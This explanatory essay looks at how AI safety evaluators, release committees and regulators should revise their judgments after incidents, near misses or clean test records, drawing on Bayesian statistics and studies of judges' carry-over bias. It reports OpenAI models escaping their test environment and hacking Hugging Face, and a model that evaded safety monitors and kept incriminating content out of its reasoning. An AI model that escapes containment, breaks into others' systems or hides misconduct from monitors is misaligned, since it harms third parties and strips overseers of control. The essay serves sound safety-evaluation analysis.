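# How recent incidents shift later AI safety judgments

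## Who judges AI safety and what it means for a standard to shift

A safety judgment is a decision about how dangerous an AI system is, or about whether its training, testing or release may go ahead. AI companies judge their own models, and outside researchers and governments judge them too. They assess models one after another, so they know how the last one turned out when they assess the next. They may ask for more proof of safety after a model breaks into another company's computers, and for less after five models in a row cause no trouble. Either reaction can be sensible, because past cases carry some information about future ones, but either can also be a mistake. The question is whether evaluators, red teams, release committees and regulators do become looser after successes and stricter after failures, and when such a shift is learning rather than error.

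### The judges

Evaluators measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for this work and covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and a score fixed in advance counts as a warning. "Deep dives" are slower and check the automated results. They include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by independent testers. OpenAI says it relies on automation because it now releases models more often.

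Red teams attack a model to find its faults. Much of this work is now automated as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse) written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to test whether the model could resist unfamiliar attacks. Human red-teamers and Gray Swan, an outside security company, also took part.

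AI models also act as graders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Inside the company, AI monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct and, if they find any, page a human who can stop the work.

Some evaluators come from outside the company they assess. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began to examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from within.

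Regulators mostly judge indirectly, by setting duties and receiving reports. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty begins only once a model is on the market, so providers may not have to report an accident with an internal prototype.

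The legal threshold for harm also differs from the company's own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Two judges applying these different thresholds can therefore disagree about the same model even if neither has changed their standard.

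### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Release committees come between the testers and the final decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve AI companies and found that all of them include some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. OpenAI's policy has both kinds of condition and sets out who does what.

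The testers' results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and it can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

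The group then considers a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. Under the framework, it should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

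The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. So the standard applied in practice may differ from the committee's. It can also shift when testers change the score they treat as a warning, when the group reads the reports differently, or when the chief executive accepts more or less remaining risk. Someone who sees only the release date cannot tell which of these changed.

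This arrangement dates from April 2025, and parts of it are changing. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both oversight bodies remained in place after the announcement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board committee in September (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026), and three dismissed safety employees wrote to both bodies in October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). It is less clear who does the assessments beneath them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks and spread its work across other teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

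The range of decisions is growing too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A committee that once judged only the finished product would then judge a model repeatedly during training, giving each verdict more chances to influence the next.

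### Incidents, near misses and clean records

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, bases its classification on the damage, a cyberattack on another company's infrastructure that resulted directly from the malfunction.

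A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. An escape like this that hurts nobody is a near miss. It is also an incident, because the model broke a limit. It matters a great deal whether the people in charge treat it as an incident, because if they record only that no harm was done, they count the escape as a success.

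A clean record is a run of tests or releases with no recorded incident. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its models had been running at the time, and planted decoy targets around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the decoys in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Eight days after that report, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of Astra's system card, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason for caution was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested.

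The reason for a clean safety record also matters. In April 2025 OpenAI said it was confident in its past releases because the models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. A clean record with such models is weak evidence about safeguards, because nothing had yet seriously tested them.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, distinguishes two reasons a judge's verdicts can change. One is a change in sensitivity, which is how well the judge tells dangerous cases from safe ones. The other is a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence of danger the judge requires before saying stop.

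Suppose that testing gives every AI system a danger score. The scores of safe systems follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0, and those of dangerous systems follow one with a mean of 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap, and some safe systems score higher than some dangerous ones. A committee has to choose a threshold and stop every system that scores above it.

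| Line | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped | Dangerous share of all stopped, if both kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 75% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 91% |

Moving the line from 1 to 0.5 tightens the standard. The committee then lets through 7 of every 100 dangerous systems instead of 16, but it also holds back 15 more of every 100 safe systems. Moving the line to 1.5 loosens the standard, and the committee lets through 31 of every 100 dangerous systems. The test is equally good at separating dangerous systems from safe ones in all three rows.

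A better test can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the line cannot do. If the test raised the mean score of dangerous systems to 3, a committee with its line at 1.5 would stop 93% of the dangerous systems and only 7% of the safe ones. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluations should have high recall and high precision, which correspond to the second and fourth columns of the table. With a given test, moving the line raises one and lowers the other.

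Real cases show both quantities. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a low criterion, and the company applied it to Astra when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Astra's system card also includes an example of a probable loss of sensitivity. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If a monitor misses more misconduct for this reason, its sensitivity has fallen even though nobody has relaxed a rule.

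### Why a verdict may change after an incident

Suppose a committee approved one model, an incident followed, and the committee then stopped the next model. There are four possible reasons.

1. The systems changed. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High in cybersecurity and rated Astra Critical because Astra could do more. The same line, applied to a more dangerous system, gives a different verdict.
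2. Beliefs about the systems changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, by the chief scientist's account, OpenAI had underestimated it. The break-in revealed what the model could already do. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which such a discovery should move a judgment.
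3. The cost of an error changed. If safe and dangerous systems are equally common and both errors cost the same, the cheapest place for the line in the worked case is 1. If letting a dangerous system through costs about 2.7 times as much as stopping a safe one, the cheapest place is 0.5.
4. The criterion moved for no good reason. The committee sees the same evidence about the same kind of system, with the same things at stake, and demands a different amount of proof because the last case is fresh in its mind.

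An unexplained change in the criterion is always a distortion, meaning a change in judgment that the evidence does not warrant. The other three kinds of change can also be distortions. For example, a committee may be right to raise its estimate of danger after an incident but raise it too much.

A further difficulty is that a company and the public bear different losses from a failure. After a public accident, another failure may cost the company more in lawsuits and lost customers while the harm to everyone else stays the same. Tightening its standard may then be rational for the company without giving the public any new information about the danger. Weighing losses can also justify loosening a standard. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on the reasoning that OpenAI's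 safeguards can then prevent less of the total harm. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. In the worked case, with equal numbers of safe and dangerous systems, a committee with its line at 1 stops half of the systems it reviews. If it tightens the line to 0.5, it stops 62%. But it would also stop 62% with the line still at 1 if the share of dangerous systems rose from 50% to about 68%. Counting approvals and refusals before and after an incident is therefore not enough to show that a standard has shifted. One also needs to know what mix of systems the judges reviewed.

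Several causes also often occur together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) linked the company's stronger safeguards to two developments within a few weeks: the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The incident changed what OpenAI believed about its models and its defences, and Astra was a more capable system. It is unclear how much OpenAI would have tightened its safeguards in response to either one alone.

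Few studies observe AI release committees directly. Companies publish their rules and, for major releases, some of the reasoning behind a decision. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, its evaluations and any other deciding factors, subject to redaction, but this does not include the Safety Advisory Group's deliberations or the cases in which leadership overruled it. Outsiders cannot give the same committee the same file twice, once after an accident and once after a quiet year. Researchers have run similar experiments with people who judge other things, but it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI.

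## How far an incident or a clean record should move a judgment

Calling a reaction to an incident excessive requires some idea of how large a reaction the incident justified. Probability theory gives an exact answer in simple cases, where one failure should often change a judgment much more than one success. The answer is harder to work out when the system changes between tests, or when an incident exposes a mistake in the reasoning behind a safety claim. Those cases need further assumptions, and reasonable people can disagree about them.

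### Updating an estimated failure rate

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds a judge gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a model is equally likely to be careless, breaking out of its test environment in 10% of runs, or careful, breaking out in 1%. A breakout is ten times as probable with a careless model, so one breakout moves the odds of carelessness from 1:1 to 10:1. A clean run is only 1.1 times as probable with a careful model (99% against 90%), so it takes about 24 clean runs to bring the odds back to even.

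Committees seldom consider only two possible failure rates. The beta-binomial model allows any rate from 0 to 100%. It represents the judge's belief about the rate as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean, a/(a + b), is the estimated chance that the next run fails. Each failure adds 1 to a, and each clean run adds 1 to b. One can therefore think of the starting values of a and b as the numbers of failures and clean runs the judge has, in effect, already seen.

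| Evidence so far | Belief | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 99) | 1% |
| 100 clean runs | Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% |
| 100 clean runs, then one failure | Beta(2, 199) | Just under 1% |

The one failure undoes 100 successes. A committee that relaxes slightly with each quiet month and tightens sharply after an accident may be responding correctly under the model, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of bias.

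The number of clean runs needed to offset one failure depends on how common failures are. If the estimated failure rate is m, it takes 1/m − 1 clean runs, which is 99 at a rate of 1% but only 3 at 25%. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example of the higher rate, in which a taxiing aircraft's safety barrier failed 8 of 32 flight tests. One more failure would raise the estimate from 25% to about 27%, and three clean tests would bring it back to 25%.

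The size of the jump depends on the strength of the initial belief. Beta(10, 990) has the same 1% mean as Beta(1, 99) but represents ten times as much evidence. If the next run fails, the estimate rises to 1.1% under Beta(10, 990) and to 2% under Beta(1, 99). Two committees can therefore see the same failure and one will double its estimate while the other hardly changes its own, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. To show that one of them overreacted, a critic has to show that the committee's initial belief was unreasonable given what it knew.

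The model does impose some consistency. If a committee's belief is weak enough that one failure doubles its estimate, 100 clean runs must also halve the estimate. If the committee doubles its estimate after the failure but barely lowers it after the 100 clean runs, no single beta distribution fits its behaviour. Formal tests for excessive belief change build on similar consistency requirements.

A committee also has to weigh failures against the number it expected. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1%, a model with that rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 test prompts. A single harmful answer is about seven times as probable at half that rate, so the overall result is reassuring. The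 harmful answer still counts against the model, but the 519 harmless ones together outweigh it. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the same result is 1.5 times as probable at the worrying rate as at half of it, so it counts against the model overall.

Kaur concludes that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure where harm is fairly common, and weaker evidence where harm is rare. The two are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.13%. At 1%, the clean record carries 1.4 times as much information as the failure, but this comparison needs some care because both results favour the safer hypothesis. The finding about rare harms matters a great deal for release committees, whose worst cases are rare. At a rate of one in 100,000, a single harmful answer carries about 266 times as much information as 520 harmless ones.

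### What a clean record can rule out

If a model has a failure rate of p, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is close to 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in n runs more than 95% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure.

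By this rule, 300 clean runs leave an upper bound of about 1%. They do not rule out a 1% rate, since about one in twenty systems with that rate would pass all 300. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed: 29 to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Five releases in a row without trouble leave a bound of 45%.

A clean record rules out a high failure rate more easily than a low one. In OpenAI's decoy test, Sol's attack rate was 56%. A model with that rate would produce twenty independent clean runs less than once in ten million attempts, so twenty such runs from Astra would be overwhelming evidence that it behaves differently from Sol. They would still leave an upper bound of 13.9% on Astra's own rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, has a result of the same size, with 0 false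 admissions among 20 components. It reports the 13.9% upper bound, compares it with a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance, and does not claim that its evaluator makes no false admissions.

Treating an upper bound as a best estimate can make a committee too strict. Starting from Beta(1, 99), 300 clean runs bring the estimated rate down to 0.25%, a quarter of the rule-of-three bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that one should use all the available information and the full range of uncertainty, partly because conservative figures may backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly argues that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If a committee multiplies the worst plausible rates for successive steps, the result will be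 higher than anyone believes the overall rate to be.

The number of clean runs needed depends on how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. Kaur calculates the number for a regulator who considers it 100 times worse and initially thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be a worrying rate or half that rate. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

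For the most dangerous failures, the failure-free record required is impractically long. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in a passenger aircraft. They showed that an observer with no prior belief who sees software run for some number of hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run as long again. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

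An observer can accept a demanding reliability claim after a short test only if they were already confident before it. In one example, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but it is tested for only a thousand. One initial belief that would meet this requirement after a failure-free test already gives the software a 46% chance of surviving the million hours, so the test raises the observer's confidence by only four percentage points. When a committee says that testing has convinced it that a risk is extremely low, its confidence probably comes mostly from assumptions about how the system was built.

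In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument 18 years after first publishing it. They observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the doubt had moved to whether the testing equipment reproduces real conditions and recognises a failure when one occurs. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

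Evidence can also get stronger without more tests. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward safety, as much as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts would when the worrying harm rate is 0.1%. The shift is this large because the campaign succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. If the attackers beat almost every model, dangerous or acceptable, one failed campaign would be weak evidence of safety. A failure is also weaker evidence if the model notices the campaign and behaves better while it lasts.

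These calculations treat all failures as alike, but developers often fix the failures they find and worry about the kinds they have not seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure. Their method extends the work of the statistician I. J. Good, whose classic estimate is the share of observations of types seen exactly once. If 1,000 sessions with a coding agent turn up 12 kinds of failure once each, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 1.2%. A new kind of failure is therefore worse news than the fifth repeat of a familiar one, because it suggests that more unseen kinds remain.

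Li and colleagues also address the temptation to stop testing when the results look good. A team might patch its model after each failure, restart its count, and release the model after 299 clean runs in a row. Even if the patches do nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1%, the team will eventually get its 299 clean runs, after about 1,900 runs on average. The usual bound assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance, while Li and colleagues' bound remains valid whenever the developer chooses to stop. On real records of coding agents, their bound was also tighter than a simple correction of Good's method.

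### Old evidence about new systems

AI companies replace their models every few months, and a clean run with last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's. Suppose a committee makes 100 test runs with each generation, all of them clean, and each new generation halves the weight of earlier runs. The current generation's runs count for 100, the previous generation's for 50, the one before that for 25, and the total never exceeds 200. The rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate, which is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, therefore never falls below 1.5%. A committee that gave ten generations equal weight would claim a bound of 0.3%.

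Discounting also makes a committee react more strongly to new failures. If it keeps Beta(1, 99) as its initial belief, its estimate cannot fall below about 0.33%, and one failure doubles it to about 0.66%. With equal weights over ten generations, the same failure would raise the estimate from 0.09% to 0.18%, a much smaller rise in absolute terms. After one more clean generation, the discounted failure counts as half a failure, and the estimate falls to 0.5%. This kind of recency weighting is right when models change fast, though to an outsider the committee may seem to overreact and then forget.

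The right discount is much less clear, and the factor of one half is only an illustration. The same clean runs could count for up to 1,000 if evidence kept 90% of its weight from one generation to the next, but for only 100 if it kept none. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem in asking how far a record of successful products supports the next one. The new product might differ from the old ones in some important way, and there was no convincing measure of similarity for software. Even without such differences, an observer with no prior belief who had seen a method succeed five times out of five would put the chance of failure next time at one in seven.

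One way to set the discount is to check how well one generation's results have predicted the next's. For attacks on decoys, Sol's 56% would have been a very poor forecast of Astra's 0%, which suggests a heavy discount for that behaviour. But one pair of models is too little evidence to set a number, and other behaviours may be more stable.

How much a past failure should count depends on its cause as well as its age. When a model misbehaves because of a quirk in its training, the failure may reveal little about a successor with different training. But if staff failed to switch on the monitoring, the failure is still relevant, because the same staff and procedures will handle the next model. A committee may therefore be right to discount some past evidence more than other evidence, but it should not set the discount by whether the evidence is favourable. For example, it would be a distortion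 to dismiss an accident because it involved an old model while citing that model's clean runs in favour of the new one.

Repairs also change the system, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix may introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the possible harm. To be as confident after the repair as just before the failure, a judge would need to be confident that the repair added no fault. They saw no way to gain that confidence except a long period of use in which the repair caused no failure. Later repairs also improve reliability less, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In their data on a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew not quite fourfold.

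### What a near miss reveals

A near miss is both good and bad news, since a dangerous event began but did not end in disaster. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) cites Bier and Mosleh's 1990 argument that this makes accident precursors ambiguous. It adds that some people will conclude from a harmless precursor, rightly or wrongly, that the system is safer than they had believed.

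*Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) treats the chance of a nuclear core melt as the chance of a precursor multiplied by the chance that the rest of the plant's protection then fails. This split helps because a near miss is evidence about both factors. It tends to raise the estimate of the first, and it lowers the estimate of the second if the remaining protection worked.

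Suppose an AI system has an estimated 1% chance per run of escaping its test environment, and monitoring misses an estimated 20% of escapes. The chance of an escape that nobody stops is then 0.2% per run. Now suppose one escape occurs and no harm follows. The table gives the new estimate for two committees. One had little evidence about escapes and started with Beta(1, 99) for the chance of an escape, while the other had a great deal and started with Beta(100, 9900). Both started with Beta(1, 4) for the chance that monitoring misses an escape.

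| What the investigation finds | Little earlier evidence about escapes | Much earlier evidence about escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring caught the escape | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| Monitoring missed it, and luck prevented harm | 0.66% | 0.34% |

The estimated risk falls only in the top-right case. That committee already knew how often escapes happen, so it learned only that monitoring worked. The escape surprised the other committee, which raises its estimate more than the monitoring's good performance lowers it. In the bottom row, both committees should become more worried, although the visible outcome is the same as in the top row, so somebody has to find out why no harm occurred. If monitoring was switched off, as it was on the model that broke into Hugging Face, it cannot be the reason an escape was harmless.

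In Lewis' own calculation, estimated reactor risk fell by a factor of 2 to 4. Lewis started from earlier official estimates and updated them using the number of precursors observed and the absence of a core melt, and presented the model as an illustration. The result also depends on how one classifies the worst event in the record. The National Academy of Engineering describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a partial core meltdown, and counting it as a core melt would have weakened the reduction or reversed it.

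A long series of near misses should lead a judge to question how near they were. The forum post *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* gives a hypothetical example of 20 dangerous years without a catastrophe. This record is about 375,000 times as probable if the chance of catastrophe in a dangerous year is 5% as it is if the chance is 50%. Someone who put the risk at 50% in each of the 20 years should therefore doubt that estimate. But the argument works only if the years were alike, so a committee could not rely on it if its models grew more capable each year while the safeguards stayed the same.

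*An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's chance of failure in normal conditions generally differs from its chance of failure in an accident, because the accident affects the system. The two chances are still related because the same components are involved. Monitoring that catches a clumsy escape attempt therefore gives a committee some reassurance that it would catch a skilful one, but less than if every catch counted equally.

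### When an incident refutes an assumption

Some incidents show that the judge's model is wrong, whereas those discussed so far only change an estimate within it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the probability that the argument was flawed would be about 99.9%.

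Safety arguments for AI often rely on several layers of protection, and multiplying the layers' failure rates assumes that they fail independently. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, 0.01% of attacks will get past both. Without assuming independence, *R-BED* notes, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to the lower of the two individual rates. Here that upper limit is 1%, which is 100 times the estimate that assumes independence.

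Suppose a committee is 95% sure that its two safeguards are independent and sees a 5% chance that they share a weakness that makes them always fail together. It estimates the chance of a joint failure at about 0.06% per attack. Then one attack gets past both. A joint failure is 100 times as probable if the safeguards share the weakness, so the committee should now be 84% sure that they do, and its estimate should rise fourteenfold, to about 0.84%. The single failure in the earlier example only doubled an estimate. This one has a larger effect because it is strong evidence against independence, the assumption that kept the estimate low.

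Getting back to 95% confidence in independence would take about 460 further attacks with no joint failure, if the safeguards stayed the same. Days without an attack would not count, because they do not test the safeguards. In practice, the company would look for the common weakness and change the safeguards, and it would then need evidence about the new ones.

*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) offers a precedent for building this asymmetry into the mathematics. It deals with components that may fail alone or several at once. In its example, an engineer halves the upper estimate for multiple failures only after ten failures of a single component, but halves the lower estimate for single failures after one multiple failure. The paper treats both settings as reasonable choices for the engineer to make beforehand.

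Separately written programs may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would work where another failed. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. The teams made similar errors, and some inputs were hard for everyone. An AI monitor built from the same kind of model it watches could likewise fail on the same cases as that model.

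Near misses can reveal that two kinds of failure are linked before an accident does. The National Academy of Engineering explains that if the two are positively correlated, precursors involving both will turn up more often than they would if the failures were independent. A committee could therefore learn that two of its safeguards share a weakness by studying escapes that got past both but were stopped by a third.

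When an incident refutes an assumption, it should also affect judgments of other systems that relied on it. Suppose a company defended five models with the same argument about independent safeguards, and an incident with one of them shows that the argument is wrong. Treating the other four more strictly is then rational updating rather than carry-over, because the incident is evidence about them too. An incident caused by a fault that only one model had would not justify stricter treatment of the others.

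### Missing reports and shared causes

All of these calculations need honest counts, which people judging safety often don't have. Failures are especially likely to be left out. The National Academy of Engineering notes that records of accident precursors can increase a company's liability if an accident follows, so some organisations prefer to pass on such warnings by word of mouth. A high reporting threshold also leaves out unexpected kinds of trouble, but a low one lets in so many false alarms that the serious reports are hard to find.

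Missing reports weaken a clean record. If a failure has only a 50% chance of reaching the committee, 300 runs without a reported failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. If the chance is 10%, the bound is 10%. Reports can mislead in the opposite direction after an accident, when staff start to report things they used to ignore. A regulator may then see the number of reports triple even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

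Outsiders also tend to hear about failures without hearing how many trials produced them. Three break-ins in 300 runs should prompt a very different response from three in 3 million. A reported zero is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result concerned repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which its model had 30 tries each. In Google's report on Gemini, the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30 with the difficulty of the challenge. The rule of three cannot be applied directly to any of these numbers, and a published "0%" with no number of trials may be a rounded figure. The paper searched specifically for results near zero, so it does not establish how common such reporting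 is.

When test results share a cause, counting them separately overstates the evidence. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction, under which 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 150 independent prompts. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur also counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial.

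Failures cluster in the same way. If one wrongly configured test environment lets a model into four companies' computers, a committee that enters four independent failures into its beta distribution will raise its estimate of the failure rate too far. But counting only one failure may understate the severity, since the four break-ins show how much damage a single mistake can do. The committee should count one failure when estimating how often things go wrong, and use the number of victims to estimate how bad a failure is.

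## How one verdict affects the next

Under Bayes' rule, an earlier case should affect a later judgment only as far as it is evidence about the later case. But people and AI models that grade other work also react to earlier cases that give no evidence about the next one. This reaction, called carry-over, always distorts the judgment.

Suppose a committee has just passed several clearly safe AI systems, and the next one is borderline and unrelated to them. The earlier verdicts could affect this one in at least four ways. Under the gambler's fallacy, people feel that a streak is due to end, so the committee would expect the next system to be dangerous before reviewing it. Under contrast, people judge a case against the one before, so a borderline system looks worse after harmless ones. Under anchoring, people start from a number they saw earlier and adjust too little. If the last system got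 a danger score of 1 out of 10, the committee would score this one too close to 1. Finally, when dangerous systems become rare, the committee may widen its definition of "dangerous" to include borderline ones.

| Kind of carry-over | Standard after safe systems | Standard after dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Tighter | Looser |
| Contrast | Tighter | Looser |
| Anchoring | Looser | Tighter |
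| Redefinition | Tighter | Looser |

Only anchoring fits the common expectation that success loosens standards and failure tightens them. The other three predict the reverse, so it matters which of them affects real judges and how strongly.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested whether one decision affected the next among US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. They compared how often people said yes after a yes and after a no, allowing for the merits of the case and each person's usual leniency. If cases arrive in random order and earlier decisions have no effect, the two rates should be equal.

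The gap between the rates also gives the share of decisions that carry-over reversed. If the overall share of yes decisions is a, and a previous yes lowers the chance of another by g, then carry-over reverses a share 2ga(1 − a) of decisions. With a at 50% and g at 10 percentage points, that is 5%.

US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges generally take them in order of arrival. Across 150,357 decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. But many judges almost always decide the same way for applicants of a given nationality, so the previous case can have little effect on their decisions. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded those judges and looked only at similar cases heard on the same day. The gap rose to 3.3 points, enough to reverse about 1.6% of decisions. After two grants in a row,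 judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials. That is a large difference for the applicant, since judges granted only 29% of applications overall.

The loan officers took part in an experiment that other researchers had run in India. In each session, they read six real loan applications in random order and approved or rejected each one, knowing that their decisions would affect their own pay but no actual loans. Some earned a flat fee for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before, and this carry-over reversed 2.6% of their decisions. Among those who approved 30% to 70% of loans in other sessions, the gap was 23 points and carry-over reversed 9% of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the gap in this moderate group shrank to 5 points.

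Alternating could have been sensible in the loan experiment, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. An officer who knew this should have grown more suspicious after each good loan. But the organisers had told the officers that the loans were drawn at random from a large pool, and the officers who had the most to gain from spotting the pattern alternated least.

When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area with fixed boundaries. Chen and colleagues could identify mistakes directly because a tracking system had recorded where each of about 1.5 million pitches went. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if the previous call was a strike. By the formula above, this reverses only about 0.4% of calls. The effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of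 the zone as for obvious ones.

Carry-over was generally weaker when people had clearer evidence about the case in front of them or a stronger reason to study it. Experienced judges, accurate umpires and loan officers who spent longer on the file all showed less of it. Carry-over was stronger when consecutive cases resembled each other. Among asylum judges, it was three times as large when the two applicants had the same nationality. Chen and colleagues caution that experienced judges may still expect a streak to end but put more weight on the evidence.

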